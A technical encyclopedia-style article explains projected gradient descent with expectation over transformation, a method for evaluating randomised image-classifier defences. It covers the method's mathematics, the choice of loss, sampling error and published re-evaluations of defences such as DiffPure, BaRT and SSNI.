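# Projected gradient descent with expectation over transformation as an attack on randomised defences

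## Randomised defences and why ordinary gradient attacks can misjudge them

Projected gradient descent with expectation over transformation (PGD-EOT) is a method for attacking randomised defences. A randomised defence is an image classifier, or a step placed before one, whose output for the same input varies with a random choice made at test time. Researchers use PGD-EOT mainly to test whether such defences withstand malicious inputs, by searching for inputs that defeat them. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard search against classifiers without randomness, and expectation over transformation (EOT) adapts it to random ones by averaging over many runs of the classifier. Because of how it uses gradients, plain PGD tends to make randomised defences look stronger than they are.

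### Adversarial examples and the terms of the test

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it by two conditions. The altered image must be close to the original under some distance measure, and the classifier's label for it must differ from the true one. For example, a photo of a cat with faint noise added meets both conditions if the classifier labels it "truck".

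The perturbation budget ε sets how close the altered image must stay to the original. Under the ℓ∞ measure, ε caps the change to any single pixel value. Under the ℓ2 measure, it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the summed squared changes. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the usual budgets on CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes) are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. On ImageNet (larger photos in a thousand classes), the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Image files store 256 levels per colour, so 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each by only about 2.3 levels, though the attacker may instead concentrate the change in a few pixels.

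Not all papers use these budgets, and scores at different budgets cannot be compared. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence built on image filters, reports results at 4/255 and at an ℓ2 budget of 1. Small pixel changes also don't match what a real attacker would do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but think that a classifier that fails under such a narrow budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

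The attacker in these tests is a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the weights and the whole defence. For a randomised defence, Athalye and colleagues assume the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the values that will be drawn. Carlini and colleagues accept keeping such a secret from the attacker if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers meet these conditions, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

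White-box knowledge helps an attacker little unless the attack uses it. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of a defence to break that particular defence. Even an evaluation that tries adaptive attacks can do them poorly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to evaluate them adaptively.

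The resulting score, robust accuracy, is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. The true figure would count only images that no alteration within the budget can cause the classifier to get wrong, but finding it for a neural network usually takes too much computation, so an attack is used to estimate it. When the attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it, and the image counts as robust in both cases. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate, and a weak attack makes it higher.

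Robustness estimates can differ greatly between attacks. One defence that cleans images with an energy-based model had a published robust accuracy of 54.90% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, retrained the model with a smoother activation function, attacked it with better gradients and measured 6.08%. The retraining explains little of the drop, since an attack of the older kind still left the retrained model at 49.80%.

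### One step of projected gradient descent

PGD starts from the original image x, or from a random point within the budget around it, and repeats one small move. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use for the ℓ∞ budget, step k is

xₖ₊₁ = Π [ xₖ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₖ, y) ) ]

L is the loss, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the true label y. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value went up a little. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves by the same amount, the step size α. This suits an ℓ∞ budget, which limits each pixel value separately, so changing one value less does not allow a larger change to another. The projection Π then clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. The method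 is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering the negative loss. For an ℓ2 budget, an attacker typically divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change if it is too long.

Du and colleagues use a step of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Four steps in one direction take a pixel to its limit, so most of their hundred steps correct the direction in which pixels move.

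PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, but a higher one may exist elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were very close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker with access only to gradients will not do much better than PGD, which partly explains why PGD is the default test.

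That evidence comes from networks whose loss is a fixed function of the image, so the gradient at step 10 and the classification after step 100 come from the same function. In a randomised defence, they come from different functions because the function changes with each random draw.

### Three families of randomised defence

Some defences randomise the input. The best-known example is Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes it as applying a random set of image transformations in random order, each with random parameters. The possible transformations include JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming and changes of colour space. The classifier itself is an ordinary network. The randomisation is meant to stop a perturbation tuned to one distortion from working under another.

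Other defences randomise the network, by drawing its weights from a probability distribution or by picking one of several trained models for each query. A simple case is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units and normally runs only during training. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) left it on at test time in networks for CIFAR-10, with dropout probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, so that every pass used a different subset of units.

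Purification, the third approach, passes the image through a generative model before classifying it. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. The defence first mixes the incoming image with random noise:

noisy image = √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise

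where a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. It then runs the diffusion model backwards from that point, removing noise over many small steps, and hands the result to a standard classifier. Noise drowns the attacker's fine pattern, and the model fills the detail back in from what it has learned about ordinary images. How much noise to add is a compromise. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images draw closer together as noise increases, but too much of it also wipes out what the picture shows. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 they went a tenth of the way along the model's noise schedule. Random numbers enter when the defence adds the noise and again at each removal step.

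Energy-based purifiers work similarly. They use a network that assigns every image an energy, which is low for images that resemble the training data. The defence moves the input towards lower energy in small steps, adding a little noise at each step. The purifier that Du and colleagues re-tested takes 1,500 such steps.

The three families are equivalent for the attacker. In each, the output depends on the image x and a set of random values θ: the chosen transformations, the dropped units, or all the noise in a purification run. A draw is one realisation of all the values in θ.

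### A gradient from one draw, a verdict from another

Suppose the attacker runs the defence once, obtains a gradient and moves the image by δ in the direction it indicates. The defence then classifies the altered image with a new draw, which has its own decision boundary. Däubener and Fischer worked out when this fails. For a classifier that is linear around the image, and an attack direction that makes some progress towards a given wrong class, the image stays safe from that class exactly when

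margin / ( ‖g‖ · cos φ ) > ‖δ‖

The margin is the true class's lead over the wrong class under the new draw, and g is the gradient of the margin. φ is the angle between the attacker's direction and the direction that shrinks the margin fastest. If the two directions coincide, cos φ is 1 and the left side is the distance to the boundary. If that distance is 0.2 and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5, the boundary is within reach. But if cos φ is 0.25, the attacker has to move 0.8, which exceeds the budget, and the attack fails. If φ is 90 degrees or more, no distance in the attacker's direction is enough.

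How bad the angle gets depends on how much gradients scatter from draw to draw. Let their mean be μ and the variance around it, summed over all pixel values, be v. Two independent draws share only the mean, while each gradient has a squared length of about ‖μ‖² + v, so the cosine between them is roughly

‖μ‖² / ( ‖μ‖² + v )

If v is nine times ‖μ‖², the cosine is 0.1 and the attacker needs ten times the distance. Because v adds up over an image's thousands of pixel values, it can get this large without much scatter in any single one. In a simulation with pairs of random 1,000-dimensional vectors, Däubener and Fischer also found that the angle widened as the variance increased and narrowed as the mean grew longer.

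If each step of plain PGD uses a fresh draw, part of the scatter cancels over many steps. But a step can still undo the one before it, and a defence with a small mean gradient and a lot of scatter may survive a test of ordinary length even though adversarial examples exist well within the budget. Gradient masking is the general term for this kind of apparent robustness, in which misleading gradients keep the attack from finding adversarial examples that exist. Athalye and colleagues call the random variety "stochastic gradients". They also describe two other varieties, caused by operations with no usable derivative and by very deep computations whose gradients vanish or explode. One defence can have several of these problems at once. BaRT, for example, is random and also contains steps, such as JPEG compression, that do not differentiate properly.

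Masking is only part of the explanation, because the inequality above involves two sources of randomness. One is the error in the attacker's estimate, which better estimation removes. The other is the defence's random draw when it classifies, which the attacker cannot know under the agreed rules. Däubener and Fischer point out that the second remains even for an attacker with infinitely many samples.

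Published comparisons often fail to show whether randomness makes a defence more robust or only spoils the attacker's gradients. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random noise-removal process in DiffPure with a deterministic one, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, and they suggested that less randomness makes a defence more vulnerable. That may be true, but removing randomness that only spoiled the gradients would produce the same drop.

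The usual test for gradient masking is also unreliable for randomised defences. An evaluator runs an attack that uses no gradients, and if it beats the gradient attack, something is wrong with the gradients. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that randomised models were the most common class to defeat gradient-free attacks as well, so passing this test was little evidence that the gradients were sound. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, avoided the problem by admitting only models with a fully deterministic forward pass. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which presents a new randomised defence, still warns that attacks which mishandle randomness overestimate the robustness of such defences, so it reports several kinds of attack side by side.

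### Answering from one draw or from many

A randomised defence can return whatever a single draw produces, or it can make N draws and combine them. Combining takes two main forms. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, average the class probabilities,

average output = (1/N) · [ p(x, θ₁) + … + p(x, θ_N) ]

and choose the class with the highest average. A majority vote counts only the winning class in each draw. The two can disagree. If two draws give the true class 55% in a two-way choice and a third gives it 1%, the vote comes out right and the average, at 37%, comes out wrong. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the image, uses a vote, with 100 copies in its original version.

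Scoring a defence on a single draw or on a majority vote changes what robust accuracy measures. If there are again two classes and the defence misclassifies an altered image on 60% of draws, a single draw is correct 40% of the time, but a vote of 101 draws is correct only about 2% of the time. If the defence misclassified the image on 40% of draws instead, the vote would almost always be correct. Voting therefore makes the result more consistent, but it can raise or lower the measured accuracy.

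Measured robust accuracy normally errs only upwards, but single-draw scoring can also make it too low. An evaluator who stops the attack at the first wrong answer will record some images as broken because of one unlucky draw, though most of them would be classified correctly on a second. Du and colleagues warn against this and score saved examples again on fresh draws. Athalye and colleagues were stricter in some of their tests, counting an attack as successful only if the defence was wrong ten times out of ten.

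In practice, an attacker may need a randomised defence to fail only once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly until the defence makes a mistake. If the defence is right with probability p on each independent try, it is right on all r tries with probability pʳ. At 90% per try, it has a 12% chance of being right on all of twenty tries. Voting over many noisy copies of the image slows this decline but does not stop it. In the paper's experiments, randomised smoothing lost accuracy under repeated tries even with 100 copies per vote, while a version that reused the same noise every time lost none.

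## How PGD-EOT is built

Expectation over transformation was originally a way to make adversarial examples that work in the physical world, rather than a way to attack defences. An image file that fools a classifier often stops fooling it once printed and photographed, because the printer, lighting and camera angle change the pixels. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) dealt with this by including such changes in the search for adversarial examples.

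### From a printed turtle to randomised defences

The attacker in that work picks a wrong "target" class in advance, along with a distribution of transformations t, such as rotations, changes of scale and added noise. The search then looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

E_t [ log P( target class | t(x′) ) ]

where E_t means the average over random transformations. The value rises as the classifier gives the target class more probability across transformations. Athalye and colleagues estimated the average by sampling new transformations at every step of the search. They also added a penalty that kept the transformed image looking like the transformed original.

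They tried this on 1,000 ImageNet photos, each with a random target class. Over 1,000 random transformations per photo, the classifier chose the target class 96.4% of the time on average and the correct class 0.9% of the time. It had been right 70.0% of the time on the unaltered photos. For solid objects, the attacker controls the surface colours, and t renders the object from a random viewpoint. The success rate was lower and varied more, averaging 83.4% over 200 pairs of object and target in simulation. The best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82% of 100 photos and a turtle in 2%. It labelled a printed baseball as its target, "espresso", only 59% of the time.

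A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and some ranges allow no adversarial example at all. In the extreme case, a defence that replaced every pixel with a random value would withstand every attack, but the classifier could not recognise anything.

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the method to attack published defences. They could sample transformations from the exact distribution by running the defence's own code, whereas the turtle attack had needed a rough model of lighting and printing errors. They also counted randomness inside the network as a transformation. Stochastic activation pruning, one of the defences they attacked, leaves the input unchanged and randomly switches off units in the network. To attack it, they ran the network ten times at each step and added up the ten gradients.

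Others arrived at similar averaging at about the same time. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest at the 2017 NeurIPS conference in which entrants had to fool classifiers they had never seen. Sangxia Huang, competing as team Sangxia, took second place in both attack tracks. Huang's untargeted attack averaged gradients over several known classifiers and a few random distortions of the image, then took a sign step. Huang dropped the random distortions for the targeted track because classifiers usually mislabelled the distorted images but seldom gave them the intended label.

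Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, used essentially the full PGD-EOT attack against networks that label every pixel of a scene. Random JPEG compression, blurring, colour jitter and conversion to grey had each seemed to protect these networks. Averaging the gradient over ten random transformations before each sign step left compression and blurring with a marginal benefit and the other two with none.

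### Moving the gradient inside the average

To attack a randomised defence as a whole, PGD needs the gradient of the average loss over all draws θ. The attacker cannot compute that average exactly, because the noise in a purification run, for example, can take endlessly many values. EOT gets around this with the identity

∇ₓ E_θ [ L(x, θ) ] = E_θ [ ∇ₓ L(x, θ) ]

The attacker does not know the average loss over the defence's random draws, but the gradient of that average equals the average of the gradients for individual draws. The attacker can compute each of these gradients by fixing one draw and differentiating. The mean of M such gradients is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss, meaning that its errors cancel out over many repetitions.

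If the defence has finitely many possible draws with fixed probabilities, and the loss has a gradient at x for each, the identity holds because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. For continuous noise, it holds under three conditions. The distribution of θ must not depend on the image. The loss must have a gradient at x for almost every draw. Near x, the loss on each draw must have a maximum rate of change, and the average of these maximum rates over draws must be finite. Ordinary networks usually satisfy the last two conditions even though their activation functions have kinks, because a kink does not make the loss jump.

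Rounding makes a defence's output jump. Suppose a toy defence outputs 1 if a pixel value x is above a random threshold between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. Its average output is x, which has a slope of 1. But for any single threshold the output is flat on both sides of the jump, so every sampled gradient is 0 and taking more samples doesn't help. JPEG compression includes this kind of rounding, so Arnab and colleagues computed the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged, which is the simplest form of BPDA.

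Stochastic activation pruning breaks a different condition, because the probability of dropping each unit depends on the units' current values, and therefore on the image. Changing a pixel changes both the loss on each draw and the probability of that draw, but the identity leaves out the change in probability. Athalye and colleagues added up the ordinary gradients anyway and still broke the defence, so the missing term cannot have mattered much there. It could matter in a defence whose random choices depend more strongly on the input. DiffPure does not have this problem, because its random numbers come from the same normal distribution whatever the image.

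### The algorithm

The attacker fixes the budget ε, the step size α, the number of steps K and the number of draws M. For one image x with true label y, the attack with an ℓ∞ budget then runs as follows.

1. Start from x, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Make M new draws θ₁, …, θ_M of all the defence's random choices.
3. For each draw, run the complete defence on the current image, compute the loss and differentiate back to the pixels. This gives gradients g₁, …, g_M.
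4. Average them: ḡ = (g₁ + … + g_M) / M.
5. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the sign of its entry in ḡ.
6. Clip each pixel value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until K steps are complete.
8. Classify the result with draws that played no part in the attack, using the defence's own way of reaching a decision.

An evaluator may repeat the whole procedure from several random starting points. For an ℓ2 budget, steps 5 and 6 change as they do in plain PGD.

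The order of steps 4 and 5 matters because taking the sign of each gradient before averaging would give a draw with a tiny gradient as much weight as one with a huge gradient.

New draws at every step keep the attack from overfitting to a few draws. Xie and colleagues tested their defence, which randomly resizes and pads the image, with an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack overfitted to those patterns, so they optimised over the whole distribution instead. Some reuse can be acceptable when draws take a lot of computation. For the turtle and the other solid objects, each step averaged over 40 viewpoints, up to 32 of them reused from the previous step.

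PGD-EOT computes K × M gradients per image and starting point, compared with K for plain PGD. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use 200 steps and 20 draws on CIFAR-10, which makes 4,000 gradients per image, each taken through a diffusion model. Their 512 test images therefore need about two million gradients for a single row of results, which explains why they do not use all 10,000. On ImageNet they cut the steps to 20. A graphics processor with enough memory can handle several draws at once, which saves time but does not reduce the amount of computation.

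### Averaging losses or averaging predictions

The algorithm above averages the losses of separate draws. An attacker can also average the predictions first and compute one loss from the result. With cross-entropy, the usual loss, a draw that gives the true class probability p has a loss of −log p. The two objectives are then

mean of the losses = −(1/M) · [ log p₁ + … + log p_M ]

loss of the mean prediction = −log [ (p₁ + … + p_M) / M ]

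Suppose two draws give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The mean of the losses is 1.204, and the loss of the mean prediction is 0.693. What matters more for the attack is how strongly each objective responds to a small change in each probability:

| Objective | Value | Response to the draw at 0.9 | Response to the draw at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the losses | 1.204 | 0.56 | 5 |
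| Loss of the mean prediction | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |

If the attack maximises the mean of the losses over two random draws, most of the gradient comes from the draw that already misclassifies the image. The attack keeps lowering that draw's probability for the correct class, which is already 0.1, while the other draw still classifies the image correctly. If the attack maximises the loss of the mean prediction instead, both draws count equally.

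Each draw contributes −∇pᵢ to the gradient, which is the direction that lowers pᵢ, its probability for the true class. The mean of the losses weights this contribution by 1/pᵢ, which grows without limit as pᵢ approaches zero, while the loss of the mean prediction weights every draw equally.

The founding papers of EOT define the average differently. The 2017 formula averages log-probabilities, which corresponds to averaging the losses, while the 2018 formula averages the classifier's output. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, note in passing that for cross-entropy the loss of the average output does not exactly equal the average of the losses, and that the 2018 paper does not discuss this.

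For a defence that averages its predictions over many draws, the loss of the mean prediction is a better match than the mean of the losses, because it measures the output that decides the label. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) argues this for randomised smoothing. It argues that the mean of the losses leads to an image that fools the underlying network despite added noise, whereas the attacker's target is the smoothed classifier. Earlier attacks on smoothing had used the mean of the losses and had not been effective. Smoothing decides by majority vote, and a vote count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for PGD. Salman and colleagues therefore attacked the average probability instead, and found that the resulting images also fooled the vote.

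If the defence answers from a single draw, the mean of the losses is the natural choice because it is the expected loss on that draw, but it is an imperfect guide to how often the answer will be wrong. Suppose there are two classes and the defence has two equally likely draws. For image A, the defence gives the true class a probability of 0.6 on one draw and 0.001 on the other, so it is right half the time. For image B, it gives the true class 0.45 on both draws, so it is always wrong. B is the better adversarial example, but A has the higher mean loss, at 3.71 against 0.80. The loss of the mean prediction also ranks A first, at 1.20 against 0.80. An evaluator with computing time to spare has good reason to try both objectives on such a defence.

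Part of this argument reverses for targeted attacks. In the 2017 competition, a team called FatFingers attacked several networks at once and had the same choice, except that it was averaging over networks instead of random draws. Kurakin and colleagues report that averaging the losses hit the target class more often for a given number of iterations. The team argues that this objective is easier to optimise because it keeps the networks separate.

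Another possible explanation comes from the weights. A targeted attack raises the probability p of the target class, so the weight 1/p is largest for the networks it has yet to fool, which still give the target a low probability. Also, by Jensen's inequality, the mean of the losses is never smaller than the loss of the mean prediction. A targeted attacker who lowers the mean of the losses therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the mean prediction. An untargeted attacker raises the mean of the losses, which guarantees nothing about the loss of the mean prediction. FatFingers' result therefore does not contradict Salman and colleagues, who studied untargeted attacks.

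The choice of software can determine what is averaged without the user noticing. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents a widely used library whose ready-made EOT wrapper averages both the gradients and the predictions over a set number of random transformations. Averaging the loss gradients gives the gradient of the mean loss. But if the evaluator also scores the defence through the wrapper, the score is for averaged predictions, even when the real defence would use a single random draw for each prediction.

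### Sampling error and the sign step

Whichever objective the attacker picks, M draws give only an estimate of its gradient. Averaging M independent gradients divides the variance by M, so the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, and halving it takes four times as many draws.

PGD with an ℓ∞ budget discards the size of each entry, so what counts is how often the sign is right. If a pixel's gradient varies from draw to draw along a normal curve, the sign of the average is right with probability

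Φ( √M · |mean| / standard deviation )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Consider a pixel whose gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. One draw gives the right sign with probability 0.54, which is little better than tossing a coin.

We can estimate how this affects attack strength with a rough model. Suppose the pixel's mean gradient stays the same throughout the attack, the step is 2/255 and the budget is 8/255. The pixel can then move up to four steps above or below its original value, and a perfect attack would hold it at one of those limits. Its average position after many steps is as follows.

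| Draws per step (M) | Sign right | Average distance moved in the right direction, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.67 | 77% |
| 100 | 0.84 | 94% |

Twenty draws triple the useful movement even though a third of the individual steps still go the wrong way, because errors partly cancel from step to step. Going from 20 draws to 100 takes five times as much computation and adds far less. A smaller step size would also help an attacker who uses one draw, since more steps would have to go in the same direction before the pixel reached its limit. Some of the averaging can therefore happen across steps, and experiments are needed to show whether a fixed amount of computation is better used for more steps or more draws.

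More steps cannot always replace more draws. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +0.1 on nine draws out of ten and −2 on the tenth. The mean is −0.11, so the pixel should move down. An attacker with M = 1 moves it up nine times out of ten, and extra steps make it more likely to stay at the wrong limit. With M = 20, the average has the right sign unless all twenty draws miss the rare case, so the step is right 88% of the time. Averaging losses can make such lopsided gradients more common because it gives a large weight to the few draws that are already badly wrong.

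However, the sign errors fall mostly on pixels with a small mean effect on the loss, where they do the least harm. A pixel whose mean gradient is as large as its standard deviation gets the right sign from a single draw 84% of the time. Still, an image has thousands of pixels with unreliable signs, and their effects add up.

Salman and colleagues point out that the sampled gradient of the loss of the mean prediction is biased, because the logarithm of a sample average is not on average the logarithm of the true average. This bias is mostly harmless for PGD. The sampled gradient is the average of the −∇pᵢ, which is unbiased, divided by the average of the pᵢ. The divisor is the same positive number for every pixel, so it has no effect once the attacker takes the gradient's sign or divides the gradient by its length.

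Variance between draws is the bigger problem. Salman and colleagues also tried an unbiased gradient estimate that needs no differentiation and instead multiplies each noise sample by the probability that the network gives the true class under that noise. The attack was quite weak, and they suspect that the variance was too high. With their standard estimate, they used up to 128 draws and saw no substantial improvement beyond that.

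When a single new draw decides the label, its own scatter remains however many draws the attacker averages. With μ as the mean gradient and v as the total variance, as before, the cosine between the average of M draws and the gradient of the deciding draw is roughly

‖μ‖² / √( (‖μ‖² + v/M) · (‖μ‖² + v) )

If v is again nine times ‖μ‖², the cosine is 0.10 for one draw, 0.26 for 20 and 0.30 for 100. With infinitely many draws it would reach only 0.32. Because of this remaining mismatch, Liu and Wei regard EOT as a transfer attack from an averaged defence to one particular draw.

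### Deciding what goes inside the averaging loop

In the algorithm, the attacker runs "the complete defence" on every draw. If a defence has both random and non-random parts, the attacker still has to decide how to do this. One example is SSNI, a defence by Sun and colleagues. DiffPure and similar purifiers add the same amount of noise to every image, whereas SSNI uses a separate network to estimate how far each image lies from ordinary, clean images and adds more noise the further away it is. The purifier then works as before.

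An attacker who ignored this extra part would compute gradients for the wrong amount of noise. Sun and colleagues include it in their adaptive attack, but outside the averaging loop. At each step they compute the noise level once for the current image, average the gradient over 20 purification runs at that level, and take the sign step. They say the random draws hardly affect the noise level and that computing it once saves time.

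On ImageNet, SSNI adds about 5.5 seconds to classifying one image. With 20 steps and 20 draws run one after another, computing the noise level inside the loop would add about 36 minutes per image, compared with under two minutes outside it.

The more the noise level varies for a fixed image, the more the shortcut can weaken the attack. The defence bases this level on an average over randomly noised copies of the image, so an estimate from a few copies will fluctuate. Sun and colleagues argue that the fluctuation is small, in which case sharing one estimate among 20 runs changes little. If it were large, all 20 gradients in a step would share the same error, and averaging them would not reduce it. Parts of the defence that vary noticeably between draws therefore belong inside the loop. A part that depends only on the image can stay outside if the attacker recomputes it at every step, because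 the image changes.

The gradient may not pass through the choice of noise level. An attacker could gain by making the image look clean to the estimating network, because the defence would then add less noise and remove less of the perturbation. Finding such changes with PGD requires the gradient of the noise level with respect to the pixels. But the noise level is a whole number of diffusion steps, and rounding to a whole number blocks the gradient, as it does in JPEG compression. The published algorithm includes the noise level in the loss as a function of the image, but specifies no smooth substitute for the rounding. Without one, the attack would use the current noise level at each PGD step, but the gradient would not guide it towards lowering that level.

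On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the smaller of the two classifiers tested, SSNI raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 47.98% to 48.63%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. For GDMP, another diffusion purifier, it raised robust accuracy from 36.72% to 40.95%, well beyond that variation. This larger gain may be real, but it may also arise partly because the attack handles a fixed noise level better than an adjustable one. An attack with a smooth substitute for the rounding would help to tell these explanations apart.

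## Published defences attacked again: where PGD-EOT succeeded and where it fell short

EOT became the standard way to deal with randomness because of one set of results by Athalye and colleagues. They re-examined nine ICLR 2018 papers that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Three of the broken defences made random choices at test time, and the attacks on those three included EOT.

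Earlier tests of stochastic activation pruning used only a single-step attack, with the gradient from one random draw. Athalye and colleagues ran their full EOT attack and fixed a numerical fault that made the gradients explode. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), accuracy fell to 0%. It was still below 10% when they counted an attack on an image as successful only if the model misclassified it all ten times in ten runs.

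Xie and colleagues' strongest attack on their own resizing-and-padding defence left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack on many more resizing patterns as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0.0%. The classifier gave every image the wrong label the attacker had chosen in advance, ten times out of ten. The perturbation budget was again 0.031, twice what is now usual on ImageNet.

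Guo and colleagues proposed several input transformations, including cropping. Two others rebuild parts of the image, either by dropping random pixels and filling them in smoothly or by replacing small patches with patches from clean images. They reported over 60% accuracy for the best versions and attributed this to the attacker not knowing the random choices. EOT alone defeated cropping. The two rebuilding methods are not differentiable, so the attack on them combined EOT with BPDA and reduced the strongest version's accuracy to 0%.

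These results show that the original tests were far too weak, but not that PGD-EOT is strong enough in general. The defences had used ordinary classifiers with little robustness of their own, and none had faced a long attack that averaged over new random draws. Later re-evaluations started from PGD-EOT and found that it had badly overestimated the robustness of some defences.

### Random transformations and noisy gradients

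BaRT, a defence that applies many random transformations in random order, came out after the 2018 study. Sitawarin and colleagues found that it had been tested with poor substitute gradients, so they built a similar defence using only transformations that are differentiable or have a smooth replacement. It draws from a pool of 33 types of transformation and averages the class probabilities over 20 draws. They used an automated search to tune the transformations and make the defence as robust as possible.

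They attacked it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 16/255. On Imagenette, PGD-EOT with ten draws per step lowered accuracy from 89.04% to 70.79%, which would have suggested strong robustness at such a large budget, but their improved attack lowered it to 6.34%. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 33.83% under PGD-EOT and 29.91% under the improved attack.

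The improvements came from treating the attack as an optimisation problem with noisy gradients. For a smooth convex problem, the error after K steps is at most roughly proportional to

1/K + σ/√K

where σ is the typical size of the noise in each gradient estimate. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the formula is only a guide. It suggests that noise is the main obstacle in a long attack, because the second term shrinks more slowly. Halving that term takes four times as many steps, or half the noise.

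Sitawarin and colleagues first changed the loss. Their attack averages the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts to probabilities, and maximises the highest average score of any wrong class minus the average score of the true class. The advantage is clearest with two classes. The table shows how strongly each objective responds to a small change in one draw's lead for the true class, omitting factors common to all draws.

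| Probability of the true class on the draw | Mean of the losses | Loss of the mean prediction | Loss on the mean logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 |

Draws that are confidently right contribute almost no gradient to either objective that uses probabilities, although the attacker still has to change them. The loss of the mean prediction gives every draw's probability equal weight, but a probability near 1 hardly moves when the pixels change. Logits do not flatten out this way. After 800 steps on Imagenette, accuracy was 71.70% with the mean of the losses, 65.06% with the loss of the mean prediction and 58.26% with the loss on the mean logits.

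The next change came from research on transfer attacks, which build an adversarial example on one model and use it against another, much as EOT builds one on some random draws and uses it against others. Of four transfer techniques, only the skip gradient method helped after 800 steps, lowering accuracy from 58.26% to 51.68%. The other three left accuracy between 59.69% and 65.28%. The skip gradient method applies to residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to a copy of its input. It halves the gradient that flows back through each block's layers, so more of the total comes through the direct copies. Sitawarin and colleagues expect that part of the gradient to vary less between draws.

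The last change was momentum, which moves the image along a running total of past gradients instead of the latest one:

vₖ₊₁ = μ · vₖ + sign(ḡₖ)

where ḡₖ is the average gradient at step k and μ, a number below 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. Momentum lets the attacker reuse draws from earlier steps. If μ is 0.9 and the true gradient changes slowly, the running total is about as steady as a plain average over 19 steps. At ten draws per step, that covers 190 draws for the price of ten. The best value of μ varied from one setting to another, and one of the three failed transfer techniques was itself a form of momentum. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore used an existing method called AggMo, which keeps several running totals with different values of μ and averages them.

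The improved attack also differs from ordinary PGD-EOT in how it samples the order of the transformations. PGD-EOT picks a new random order for each of its ten draws, while the improved attack uses one order for all ten draws in a step and picks another for the next step. This change alone lowered the model's accuracy under PGD-EOT on Imagenette from 70.79% to 51.44%.

Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this gain to lower variance between the signs of the gradients, which fell from 0.97 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 means that each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. At 0.97, a typical sign is right on about 59% of draws. But their figure measures variance among draws in the same step, which falls when those draws share an order. Sharing an order also makes the average gradient a noisier estimate of the average over all orders, because errors due to the order no longer cancel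 within the step. The result also contradicts the principle that strongly varying parts of a defence belong inside the averaging loop. The sign step might explain the result, because gradients for different orders may largely cancel, leaving signs that are mostly noise. Draws with the same order may agree on a direction that works for that order, and later steps can correct for the others.

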